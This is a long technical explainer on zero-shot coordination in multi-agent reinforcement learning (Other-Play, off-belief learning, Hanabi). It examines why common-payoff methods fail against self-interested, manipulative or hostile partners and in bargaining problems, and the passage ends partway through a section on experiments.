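# Why common-payoff coordination methods break down against adversarial partners

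## Coordinating with unfamiliar partners who share one reward

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of building an agent that acts well with an independently trained partner at their first meeting, with no earlier joint training or agreement. It belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem its current form. One of its motivating cases was self-driving cars, which several firms build separately but which have to get past one another in traffic. Work on the problem almost always assumes that all the agents receive the same reward, a single number that measures how well they have done. Agents trained on that assumption can do badly with a partner whose reward is different.

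An agent's policy is its rule for acting. It assigns a probability to each action the agent could take next, given everything the agent has seen and done so far. After each step, the environment produces a numerical reward. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for a little less. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

Researchers write the cooperative version of this set-up as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The world is in some state. Each agent gets its own partial view of that state and picks an action using its own policy. The two actions together move the world to a new state, possibly with some randomness, and produce a reward. For two agents with policies $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$, the expected return is

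$$J(\pi^1,\pi^2)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,R(s_t,a^1_t,a^2_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a^1_t$ and $a^2_t$ are the two actions, and the discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards. Notice that $R$ has no index for the player. There is one reward function and so one $J$, which means that no agent in a Dec-POMDP can gain at its partner's expense. The formalism has no way even to describe such a gain.

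The usual way to find a good pair of policies is self-play, which trains the two together to maximize $J$. The self-play score is the return the trained pair earns. Cross-play mixes pairs from different training runs. Given one pair from run A and another from run B, the cross-play score is the average of two returns, one from matching A's first player with B's second and the other from matching B's first with A's second. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, describe the difference between average self-play and average cross-play as the standard check on whether agents can work with unfamiliar partners. A large gap means that the agents rely on conventions (ways of acting or signalling that work only if the partner follows them too) and that each training run arrived at its own.

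Hu and colleagues allow the designers to agree in advance on a learning rule, a general recipe for turning any Dec-POMDP into a policy. The designers are not allowed to agree on the resulting policies or on names for the actions. For example, driving on the left is a good policy, but two designers who never speak cannot both know to choose it.

### The lever game and Other-Play

Hu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a small game. Two strangers each pull one of the same ten levers, without talking. If they pull the same lever, they each get 1 point, and otherwise they get nothing. The levers carry no labels, so neither player has a reason to prefer one. A random pull matches the partner's one time in ten, which gives an expected reward of 0.1.

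If the payoff for matching on one lever drops from 1 to 0.9, the strangers can do far better, because that lever now stands out. If both pull it for that reason, they get 0.9 every time. If both go for the higher payoff instead, they choose blindly among nine identical levers, and their expected reward is 1/9, or about 0.11.

A successful self-play run would never arrive at this answer, the 0.9 lever. A pair that trains together can settle on, say, the fourth lever and collect 1 point in every round, so $J$ is higher for each of the nine 1-point levers than for the 0.9 lever. When Hu and colleagues ran the experiment with 30 random seeds, the self-play agents approached 1 point in training but then failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

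Other-Play, the method they proposed, changes what training maximises. A symmetry of a game is a relabelling of its states, actions and observations that leaves the game itself unchanged. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry, while the 0.9 lever has to stay where it is. Write $\Phi$ for the set of all symmetries and $\phi(\pi^2)$ for the partner's policy after the relabelling $\phi$. The Other-Play objective is

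$$J_{OP}(\pi^1,\pi^2)=\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\left[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

with $\phi$ drawn uniformly at random. In words, it is the average return with a partner who plays the same policy but may have broken the ties differently. Suppose both players always pull the fourth lever. A random relabelling sends the partner to any of the nine with equal chance, so this plan scores 1/9. Always pulling the 0.9 lever scores 0.9, because no relabelling moves it. In practice the trainer gives each agent a freshly shuffled version of the game in every episode and otherwise runs self-play as usual.

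*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) uses an even smaller example, in which the players can lose points. Each player picks one of three actions. If both pick the first, or both pick the second, they earn 2. If one picks the first and the other the second, they lose 2. If either picks the third, they earn 1. Self-play produces pairs that earn 2 together, but players matched at random with partners from other runs average 0. Other-Play leads players to pick the third action, which always earns 1.

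Other-Play has limits even when partners share a reward, and it requires someone to supply the symmetries. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that the Other-Play objective can have several best solutions that are incompatible with each other, so two users who both follow the method correctly can still miscoordinate. Hu and colleagues had argued that Other-Play is the best rule for designers to agree on, but their argument assumed a single best solution.

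### Ad hoc teamwork

Ad hoc teamwork is an older and broader problem that closely resembles zero-shot coordination. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho et al., 2022) defines it as building an agent that can cooperate on the fly with teammates it has not coordinated with beforehand. The designer controls that agent but not its teammates, who may vary in skill, have odd habits, or be learning themselves. Much of the research therefore studies how an agent can identify what sort of teammate it has during play and adjust. Zero-shot coordination in its pure form leaves no time for this. It also makes a stronger assumption about the partner, which is that it too was built to work with strangers.

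The lever game shows the difference between the two. Suppose we train an ad hoc agent to play a best response (the policy that earns the most, given what the others do) to a population of self-play agents whose choices are spread over the nine full-reward levers. According to Treutlein and colleagues, the ad hoc agent would learn to pick among those nine at random, earning about 0.11 on average. This is the correct adaptation to partners who coordinate poorly with strangers. The 0.9 lever is the right choice only if the partner is also reasoning about how to coordinate with a stranger.

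Mirsky and colleagues class zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents receive identical rewards. Ad hoc teamwork more generally allows agents to have private goals, but the survey assumes that these goals don't conflict with the common task. For example, a footballer with a contractual bonus for goals might dribble when a pass looked better, and this would still count as ad hoc teamwork. The assumption excludes a footballer who has taken money to lose.

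### Hanabi

Most of the evidence on zero-shot coordination comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, proposed it as a test for AI, and the rules are short. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. Players hold five cards each (four in games of four or five players) and can see everyone's hand except their own. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. On a turn a player does one of three things:

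- give a hint, which names a colour or a rank and points out all the cards in one teammate's hand that match it, at the cost of one of the team's eight information tokens;
- discard a card, which recovers a token;
- play a card, which goes on its stack if it is the next one needed and otherwise costs the team one of its three lives.

Each card on a stack is worth a point, so a perfect game scores 25. Under the standard rules, a team that loses its third life scores 0, no matter how many points it had.

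There are too few hint tokens to describe every card that matters, so good players rely on conventions that give hints meaning beyond their literal content. Hu and colleagues found a self-play agent that hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Agents trained with a leading self-play method of the time averaged 23.97 with their own training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs (cross-play). Adding Other-Play raised the cross-play score to 15.32, and adding an auxiliary training task as well raised it to 22.07.

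Those 2020 figures are out of date. Forkel and colleagues took a standard learning algorithm and increased its entropy bonus, which rewards the agent during training for keeping its choices spread out and so discourages it from committing early to an arbitrary convention. After training, the agent always takes the action it rates most likely. In two-player Hanabi, teams trained with a low bonus scored 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. With a higher bonus they scored 24.48 and 24.45, slightly ahead of the best result from off-belief learning, a more specialised method. Almost no gap remains in two-player Hanabi when the partner comes from another run of the same training method. The approach failed in Yokai, a newer cooperative benchmark, where the bonus needed to close the gap was so large that the agents no longer learned to play.

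Agents from separate runs of the same code may not be very unfamiliar to each other, so Wolski and colleagues trained Other-Play agents in Yokai with 11 variants of the implementation, which differed in things like network type and learning-rate schedule. Agents from different variants scored 4.85 together, against 4.89 for separate runs of one variant, which is no meaningful difference. This is decent evidence that the compatibility comes from the method and not from shared code, though it covers only one game and one method.

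Language models still have this problem. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off, or give up 5 points to remove the wall between them and let Bob look. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Because the players haven't agreed on what the light means, the sensible choice with a stranger is to remove the wall, which guarantees a net score of 5. In one failed episode, Gemini 3 Pro interpreted "on" as naturally meaning cat, while GPT-5.2 interpreted it as naturally meaning dog. Mixed pairs of models scored well below 5 until the researchers added a written instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions.

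### Other games and other partners

Every game so far has been a common-payoff game, in which all players receive the same reward at every step. The simplest has two players who each choose a side. In these tables, the agent picks the row, the partner picks the column, and each cell lists the agent's payoff, then the partner's.

| Common-payoff: choosing a side | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
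| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

| Mixed-motive: prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

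In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. *Game Theory Week 1*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the example of matching pennies, in which the agent wants the two coins to match and the partner wants them to differ.

| Zero-sum: matching pennies | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Self-play became known for its success in two-player zero-sum games such as chess, Go and poker, where arbitrary habits do little harm. In matching pennies, for example, an agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin averages 0 against any opponent. Bard and colleagues point out that a good self-play policy in the cooperative game Hanabi has no comparable guarantee of how well it will do with unfamiliar partners.

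Agents meet the common-payoff condition only if they all receive the same reward from every outcome. Two people who want the same prize do not meet it if only one of them can have it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) observes that even teammates who both want to win may care about who scores the winning point. Developers can give two AI systems exactly the same goal, which is partly why so much research assumes a common payoff. But agents that work for different people will mostly have goals that only partly overlap.

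An unfamiliar partner can therefore go wrong in quite different ways, and the lever game is enough to tell them apart.

An *incompatible but well-meaning* partner wants the match as much as the agent does but pulls a different lever. Hammond and colleagues call this miscoordination. They produced it with two language models, one trained on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and the other on Indian rules. The models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Zero-shot coordination methods are designed for this kind of partner.

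A *self-interested* partner pursues its own reward, which differs from the agent's but need not oppose it. Suppose matching on one lever gives the partner slightly more reward, and matching on another gives the agent slightly more. Both would still rather match than miss, but they now have a reason to bargain over which lever to choose.

A *manipulative* partner influences what the agent believes or how it adapts, for the partner's own gain. If the game repeats and the agent learns from experience, the partner can choose only its favourite lever for a few rounds and wait for the agent to switch to it.

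A *hostile* partner aims to lower the agent's return. In a Dec-POMDP, this lowers the partner's own return by the same amount, so its motive must come from outside the game. If the agent always pulls the 0.9 lever, a hostile partner pulls any other lever and the agent gets nothing. Retraining would recover very little of this loss. The agent can guarantee itself about 0.1 by choosing at random among all ten levers, with slightly more weight on the 0.9 lever, provided the partner cannot predict which lever it will pull. No policy guarantees more. In the three-action game of Forkel and colleagues, the third action pays 1 whatever the partner does, so an Other-Play agent is safe even with a hostile partner. The payoffs happen to provide this safety; the Other-Play objective averages over cooperative partners who have labelled things differently, and would have favoured the third action even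 if a hostile partner had been able to spoil it.

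## What the shared reward guarantees and what fails without it

The case for using any zero-shot coordination method with strangers has the same four premises. They are that a partner that does well for itself also does well for the agent, that both players know what game they are in, that the partner's actions carry honest information, and that if the pair fails, the cause is a clash of conventions. A shared reward makes the first premise true and the other three at least plausible. Without a shared reward, each premise can be false, though some of the resulting failures are much milder than others.

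### The partner's best response helps the agent

The main theoretical argument for Other-Play concerns how the designers of agents choose learning rules. A pair of rules, one from each designer, is a meta-equilibrium if neither designer can get a higher expected payoff by switching alone. According to Hu and colleagues, if one designer uses Other-Play, it is also the best rule for the other, and both using it is the best meta-equilibrium.

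The proof is short. Relabelling both players' policies in the same way leaves the return unchanged, so averaging over one player's relabellings gives the same result as averaging over both players' relabellings independently:

$$J_{OP}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\phi_1,\phi_2}\left[J(\phi_1(\pi^1),\phi_2(\pi^2))\right]=J(\pi_\Phi)$$

$\pi_\Phi$ is the pair in which each player plays a relabelling of its policy chosen uniformly at random. A learning rule without access to labels cannot favour one relabelling over another, so it can produce only these even mixtures. Other-Play picks the mixture with the highest $J$. Neither designer wants to switch from this mixture, because $J$ is the payoff of both. This argument fails if they have separate returns $J^1$ and $J^2$, since the partner's best response raises $J^2$ but may raise or lower $J^1$.

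Treutlein and colleagues formalized the set-up as the label-free coordination game, whose players are the designers. Each designer receives a randomly relabelled copy of the same Dec-POMDP, trains a policy for every role in it, and contributes only the policy for their own role. By definition, all the designers receive the same payoff, which is the expected return of the assembled team.

The formal version exposed the problem of tied solutions. For example, suppose two players each pull one of two levers in each of two rounds, where a match earns 1, a mismatch loses 1, and each player sees the other's first pull. The best plan is to pull at random in the first round and, after a match, either both repeat that lever or both switch to the other one. These two rules are equally good, but players average 1/2 only if they follow the same rule, and −1/2 if they follow different ones. Treutlein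 and colleagues repaired Other-Play with a public tie-breaking function that ranks the tied solutions, and proved that everyone using the repaired version is an equilibrium. They were unhappy with the repair because an arbitrary ranking fixed in advance is the kind of prior agreement that zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid.

Their equilibrium proof shows where the common payoff does its work. Suppose two designers in interchangeable roles use the best rule that both can follow, with payoff $U$, and suppose one of them could gain $\delta>0$ by switching to another rule. Now let each switch independently with a small probability $p$. The new expected payoff is

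$$(1-p)^2\,U+2p(1-p)(U+\delta)+p^2C\;\approx\;U+2p\delta$$

where $C$ is the payoff if both switch. This is more than $U$, so the original rule was not the best after all, which is a contradiction. Notice the middle term. When exactly one designer has switched, the proof credits both with $U+\delta$, because one player's gain is everyone's gain.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the players don't share a reward. If both must follow the same policy, the best one is to cooperate, which gives each player 3. If both instead defect independently with probability $p$, each player's expected payoff falls to $3-p-p^2$. But when both plan to cooperate, either player can still gain at the other's expense by defecting alone.

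The guarantee weakens gradually as the players' interests diverge. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) proved the general result that Treutlein and colleagues adapted. It holds even for policies that are only locally optimal, and it survives small changes to the common payoff. If the partner's payoffs never differ from the agent's by more than $\varepsilon$, then any change of policy that the partner prefers lowers the agent's payoff by at most $2\varepsilon$. These methods can therefore tolerate a partner whose payoffs differ slightly from the agent's, but a hostile partner's payoffs differ so much that the bound is useless.

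### Both players know the same game and find the same symmetries

Other-Play needs the two designers to find the same symmetries, and a symmetry has to leave the reward unchanged. Players with different rewards can therefore have different symmetries.

Suppose, in the lever game, that the partner privately gets 1.2 points for a match on the fourth lever. The agent still sees nine interchangeable 1-point levers and one distinct 0.9 lever. The partner sees two distinct levers, the 0.9 lever and the fourth, and the fourth is worth more. If both apply Other-Play correctly to the game as they see it, the agent pulls the 0.9 lever, the partner pulls the fourth, and neither scores, even though neither wishes the other harm.

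*Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that every agent knows the exact game. Instead, each agent sees its own distorted copy of the true game and knows only the range of games that might be true and how the distortions arise. The paper reduces this to ordinary zero-shot coordination by building a larger Dec-POMDP. Its hidden state includes which game is the true one, and each agent's distorted copy becomes a private observation. Existing methods such as Other-Play can then run on the larger game unchanged.

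The simplest test has three levers, whose true values come from a bell curve centred on 5. Each agent sees the values with random errors added. If both agents pull the same lever, they receive its true value, and otherwise they lose 2. In a version with 16 rounds, each agent also sees what the other pulled in the previous round. Agents trained at one fixed level of error did well with partners who had the same level. When one partner saw the values accurately and the other saw them badly, the pair did only as well as if both had seen them badly. When agents were trained across many levels of error, the poorly informed agent learned to use what its better informed partner knew, and such pairs did about as well as two fully informed agents. Both agents need this broader training, since pairing one of them with an agent trained at a single level of error helped very little.

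None of this relaxes the shared reward, because the true game gives both players the same reward. In the larger Dec-POMDP, players can disagree about which lever is best only if at least one of them is mistaken, so an agent cannot represent a partner who sees the fourth lever correctly and gets more reward from it. The broader training also taught agents to follow a well-informed partner, which looks like a liability with such a partner. Without a shared reward, the partner's choice is evidence about which lever is best for the partner rather than for both players, but an agent that has learned to follow will follow anyway. This is an inference from the set-up, since Anwar and colleagues tested only partners who shared the reward.

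### The partner's actions are informative in good faith

In a game with hidden information, an agent has to decide what a partner's action reveals. Self-play agents use private conventions to do this. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that starts by inferring nothing from the partner's choices.

1. Fix a starting policy $\pi_0$, usually one that acts at random.
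2. When the agent has to move, work out which hidden situations fit what it has observed, on the supposition that $\pi_0$ chose every past action.
3. For each available action, estimate the return if the agent takes it in those situations and everyone, the partner included, follows the new policy $\pi_1$ from then on.
4. Favour the action with the highest estimate. These choices make up $\pi_1$.

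In symbols, the value of action $a$ after the agent has seen the history $\tau^i$ is

$$Q^{\pi_0\to\pi_1}(a\mid\tau^i)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)}\left[R(s,a)+V^{\pi_1}(\tau')\right]$$

where $\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}$ is the belief about the true history $\tau$, $s$ is the current state in that history, $\tau'$ is the history after the action, and $V^{\pi_1}$ is the return from continuing with $\pi_1$. Each choice depends only on later choices, so one can in principle solve the game backwards from its end. The answer is unique once $\pi_0$ and the amount of randomness in step 4 are settled. Two designers who never speak therefore arrive at the same policy, without anyone having to supply the symmetries. (The guarantee is for games in which players take turns. In a single simultaneous choice, such as the lever game, the method reduces to ordinary self-play.)

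A random player is equally likely to take any action whatever cards it can see. If the agent supposes that its partner acted at random, the partner's choice tells it nothing, and only the rules of the game do. This is the grounded belief:

$$\mathcal{B}_G(\tau\mid\tau^i)=\frac{P(\tau)\prod_t P(o^i_t\mid\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'}P(\tau')\prod_t P(o^i_t\mid\tau')}$$

The formula weights each possible history by how well it explains the agent's observations $o^i_t$ and contains no term for why the partner acted as it did. In Hanabi, an agent using this formula would learn from a hint that a card is green, but would not infer that its partner wants it to play the card.

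In an earlier version of the cat-and-dog game, the players can also quit, Alice for a guaranteed payoff of 1 and Bob for 0.5. Off-belief learning found the grounded solution to this version, in which Alice removes the barrier between them for a net payoff of 5.

The same payoffs show what grounded beliefs protect against. Suppose Alice is hostile and uses the light to mislead Bob. A self-play Bob who has learned that "on" means cat can lose 10. A grounded Bob learns nothing from the light, so the deception fails: a guess is worth 0 to him on average, and he quits for 0.5. Now suppose Bob is hostile. A grounded Alice gives up 5 to remove the barrier, Bob sees a cat and answers "dog", and the result is −15, when she could have quit for 1. Her beliefs about the past were sound, but in step 3 she wrongly assumed that her partner would play $\pi_1$ from then on.

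Grounded beliefs protect an agent from misleading signals but not from bad play later on. Even the protection from misleading signals is limited, because the agent can rely only on what the environment guarantees to be true. It can use hints in Hanabi because the rules forbid false ones, but it has to ignore ordinary messages because nothing forces them to be true.

Ignoring a partner's reasons also lowers the score when the partner is honest. In two-player Hanabi, grounded agents from separate runs scored 20.85 together. The researchers then repeated the procedure, using each policy as the $\pi_0$ for the next, and the fourth policy scored 23.76. From the second policy onward, the agent infers intentions from its partner's actions. If the partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner probably knows of a reason against the move. This works with partners who do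 useful things and share useful facts, but a partner with other aims can exploit it by passing up a good move to create a false impression.

### Every failure is a clash of conventions

The last premise concerns measurement. Hu and colleagues described cross-play between runs of one method as an easily computed proxy for coordination with people, because agents that fail with others trained the same way are unlikely to succeed with anyone else. Cross-play success is a sensible necessary condition, and the proxy has some support. Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club play Hanabi with an Other-Play agent, chosen for its cross-play score, and with a self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second, and the Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks. The players were presumably all trying to win, so this result does not show that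 the proxy works for adversarial partners.

Even when partners share a reward, agents that score well with others trained by the same method can score poorly with different partners. In the tests of off-belief learning, Other-Play agents scored 21.77 with agents from other runs of Other-Play, but 8.55 with a bot that imitates human players and 4.05 with a bot whose early training had rewarded it for colour hints. The fourth off-belief policy scored 16.76 and 21.78 with those two bots, respectively.

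Researchers have responded by widening the range of partners. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes several ways of doing this. Any-Play extends the cross-play test to partners trained with different algorithms. Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with partners saved at the start, middle and end of their own training, so that some are unskilled. Other methods add random bonuses to each partner's reward to imitate personal habits. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) describes a method that makes partners by mixing the agent's own policy with random play.

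The partners with random bonuses come closest to having interests of their own, but none of these partners is trying to make the agent fail. A random or unskilled partner is a poor substitute for a hostile one. In the lever game, a partner that pulls at random still matches the 0.9 lever one time in ten, while a hostile partner never does.

Like most earlier work, *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) describes arbitrary, partner-dependent conventions as the thing to avoid. Its method trains agents to look at the same prominent objects, which helps with unfamiliar partners who are also looking for common ground.

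This diagnosis misses vulnerability to a hostile partner. In both the lever game and the three-action game from the previous section, Other-Play agents earn as much in cross-play as in self-play, which is a perfect result on the standard test, but only the lever agents have no defence against a hostile partner. Cross-play cannot reveal this difference because it averages over partners who were also maximising the shared return.

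### What the agent could have secured alone

The quantity that does separate the two games is the security value, the highest expected return an agent can guarantee whatever its partner does. With $J^1$ for the agent's own return, it is

$$v=\max_{\pi^1}\min_{\pi^2}J^1(\pi^1,\pi^2)$$

Take the lever game as an illustration. The hostile partner knows how likely the agent is to pull each lever, but not which one it will pull this time. It chooses the lever on which the agent's expected gain is smallest, so the agent does best to make all ten equal. If each is to be worth $v$, the agent must pull each 1-point lever with probability $v$ and the 0.9 lever with probability $v/0.9$. The probabilities have to add up to one:

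$$9v+\frac{v}{0.9}=1\quad\Rightarrow\quad v=\frac{9}{91}\approx 0.099$$

Now suppose that the partner is hostile with probability $q$ and otherwise pulls the 0.9 lever as Other-Play recommends. Always pulling the 0.9 lever earns $0.9(1-q)$ on average. The cautious mixture earns 9/91 with either kind of partner. Caution is the better policy only if

$$0.9(1-q)<\frac{9}{91}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q>\frac{81}{91}\approx 0.89$$

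Mixing the two policies does not improve on this, because the expected return is linear in the probability of choosing each one. An agent choosing a lever should therefore keep trusting its partner until it is about 89% sure that the partner is hostile.

In a second example, the agent has a safe action that yields 3 whatever the partner does, and a joint action that yields 4 if the partner joins in and 0 if not. The security value is now 3. The joint action earns $4(1-q)$ on average, so the safe action is better once $q$ exceeds 1/4. Alice's choice between removing the barrier and quitting for 1 has the same structure, except that the hostile outcome yields −15 instead of 0. Removing the barrier earns $5(1-q)-15q$ on average, which falls below 1 once $q$ exceeds 1/5.

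| Game | Trusting policy, cooperative partner | Trusting policy, hostile partner | Security value | Caution pays if $q$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten levers | 0.9 | 0 | 0.099 | 0.89 |
| Safe or joint action | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Cat or dog (Alice) | 5 | −15 | 1 | 0.20 |

How much harm training does depends on what the agent could have secured alone. In the lever game, the agent loses 0.9 when its partner is hostile. It would lose about 0.8 of that however it was trained, because a partner can always refuse to match, so only the remaining 0.099 is due to the trusting policy. In the second game, the agent loses 4 to a hostile partner and could have kept 3 of it.

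In some games, the ordinary cooperative solution already protects the agent against an adversarial partner. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, two identical taxis each choose between two groups of passengers, and the team earns 2 if they choose different groups and 1 if they choose the same one. A taxi that tosses a coin earns 1.5 on average whatever the other does. The coin toss is also the ordinary cooperative solution, since it is the best policy for two taxis that must use the same policy.

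In Hanabi, by contrast, a hostile partner can usually throw away all three lives within a few turns, which reduces the score to 0 under the standard rules, and the agent cannot stop this. The security value is therefore close to zero, and a more cautious agent would do little better against such a partner. This may partly explain why hostile partners have had so little attention, since Hanabi is the field's favourite benchmark.

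### The shared reward as a deliberate limit

Researchers in the field can fairly reply that they never promised their methods would work outside common-payoff games. Hu and colleagues state that they study fully cooperative games and that their agents need to work only with partners also built for zero-shot play. Treutlein and colleagues note that players may prefer different equilibria, but set that difficulty aside. *Off-Belief Learning* leaves games with conflicting interests to future work. Theorems about common-payoff games still hold for those games, and coordination proved hard even with this simplification.

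The reply is sufficient when whoever deploys the agent also sets its partners' rewards, as when one company runs all the robots in a warehouse and nobody else can tamper with them. It is also good enough in practice when hostile partners are rare and the agent could achieve almost nothing alone. It is much weaker when the partners work for someone else and the agent could do reasonably well alone.

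Hu and colleagues motivated the problem with self-driving cars from competing firms. The example is awkward because both cars lose from a crash, but each would rather go first where the road narrows. Each can also stop and wait, which is slower than a smooth pass but far better than a collision. Their situation is therefore much closer to that of the agent with the safe action than to that of the strangers at the levers.

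## Partners with different interests: disagreement over how to cooperate

The two cars on the narrowing road face a bargaining problem, in which coordination can fail without any hostility. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) defines a bargaining problem as a game with several efficient equilibria over which the players' preferences conflict. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off. A pair of policies is an equilibrium if each is a best response to the other.

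In all three examples, two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, and get nothing unless they choose the same one. Each payoff pair gives the agent's payoff first, then the partner's.

| Game | Both choose Bach | Both choose Stravinsky | Different choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Symmetric Bach or Stravinsky | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

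In pure coordination, neither player cares which concert they attend, so they can fail only by following conflicting conventions. In the other two games, the agent prefers Bach and the partner prefers Stravinsky.

These games also differ from the prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious cooperative outcome and a temptation to defect from it. Bach or Stravinsky has no such temptation, because neither player gains from a mismatch, but it has two ways to cooperate and the players prefer different ones. Willingness to cooperate and willingness to demand less seem to be separate traits in language models, too. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found that models that often cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less than others in bargaining games.

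Bargaining problems also appear in richer games. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) modifies the board game Diplomacy and constructs a small example in which two players border the same neutral province. Either can take it peacefully, and both outcomes are efficient equilibria, but the players disagree about which is better.

### Why symmetry no longer settles the matter

In the lever game, symmetry ruled out the nine equal levers and left one that stood out. The symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky is also unchanged when both the players and the concerts are swapped. But this swap turns the outcome with payoffs (3, 2) into the one with payoffs (2, 3), so neither concert stands out.

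Suppose the players follow mirror-image policies, each choosing its own favourite with probability $x$. They match with probability $2x(1-x)$, and each earns $5x(1-x)$ on average, which is at most 1.25, when $x = 1/2$. Even this best policy is unstable, because if the partner chooses by tossing a private coin, the agent can raise its own average to 1.5 by always choosing Bach, which lowers the partner's to 1. In a common-payoff game, by contrast, the best symmetric policy is always an equilibrium.

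A coin toss that both players can see solves the problem. They go to Bach on heads and Stravinsky on tails, and each averages 2.5. If the game repeats, they can take turns instead, which *The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes as efficient and fair in a game with the same payoffs. People typically alternate in repeated Bach or Stravinsky, but GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

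The asymmetric game lacks this symmetry because no relabelling turns (4, 1) into (2, 2). The players could still toss a coin, but they would first have to agree that this is the right way to decide.

### Welfare functions

A welfare function scores an outcome by combining the players' payoffs into one number. It is fairly uncontroversial that the best-scoring outcome should be efficient and that the score should not depend on which player is which. These two requirements already exclude some demands. If the two equilibria gave payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), any function that met both requirements would score the first higher. Swapping the players turns (1, 11) into (11, 1) without changing the score, and both players do better with (15, 10) than with (11, 1).

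In the asymmetric game, however, three standard welfare functions give three different answers.

| Welfare function | What it maximises | Bach | Stravinsky | Shared coin toss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Sum of payoffs | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | Bach |
| Egalitarian | The smaller payoff | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | Stravinsky |
| Nash | Product of gains over no agreement | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | Coin toss |

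The coin toss gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average. If $p$ is the probability of Bach, the product of their average payoffs (the Nash welfare) is $(2+2p)(2-p)$, which is largest at $p=1/2$, the coin toss.

Stastny and colleagues use the term normative disagreement for cases where designers separately train their agents on inconsistent welfare functions. Each function may be reasonable on its own.

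The disagreement may come from the units. Doubling all the partner's payoffs makes the game symmetric again, with equilibria that pay (4, 2) and (2, 4), but doesn't change what the partner wants. Rewards set by two different firms have no natural common scale. Maximizing Nash welfare leads to the coin toss with or without the doubling, whereas the utilitarian and egalitarian choices depend on the units.

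This objection holds for the numbers in the table, but not in general. Suppose the Stravinsky outcome pays (3, 2) instead of (2, 2). Nash welfare now selects Stravinsky every time. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which is also unaffected by rescaling payoffs, gives both players the same fraction of the most each could get, and it selects Bach one time in three. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) argues that choosing between such rules means choosing an axiom, so a better optimiser would not help. It adds that designers must also specify what each agent gets if cooperation fails, which they usually leave implicit.

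### What happened in the experiments

Stastny and colleagues tested separately trained agents in four repeated games. Two of them, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, have a single cooperative outcome. In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a grid. Each earns 1 point for any coin it picks up and loses 2 whenever the other player takes a coin of its colour.

The other two games are asymmetric bargaining problems. One is the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, played repeatedly. The other is a version of the Coin Game that adds cooperation coins and disagreement coins. Both players must step on a cooperation coin together to collect it, and one of them gains more from it. Only the player of the matching colour can collect a disagreement coin. Always taking the cooperation coin maximises the total reward, but under a welfare function that also penalises inequality,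 the player who gains less can sometimes take a disagreement coin.

The researchers used two learning algorithms known for producing cooperation. In LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), an agent accounts for how its learning will affect its partner's. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat first trains a pair of policies to maximise a chosen welfare function, along with a separate punishment policy. During play, it compares the partner's actions with the cooperative ones and punishes the partner if it appears to defect.

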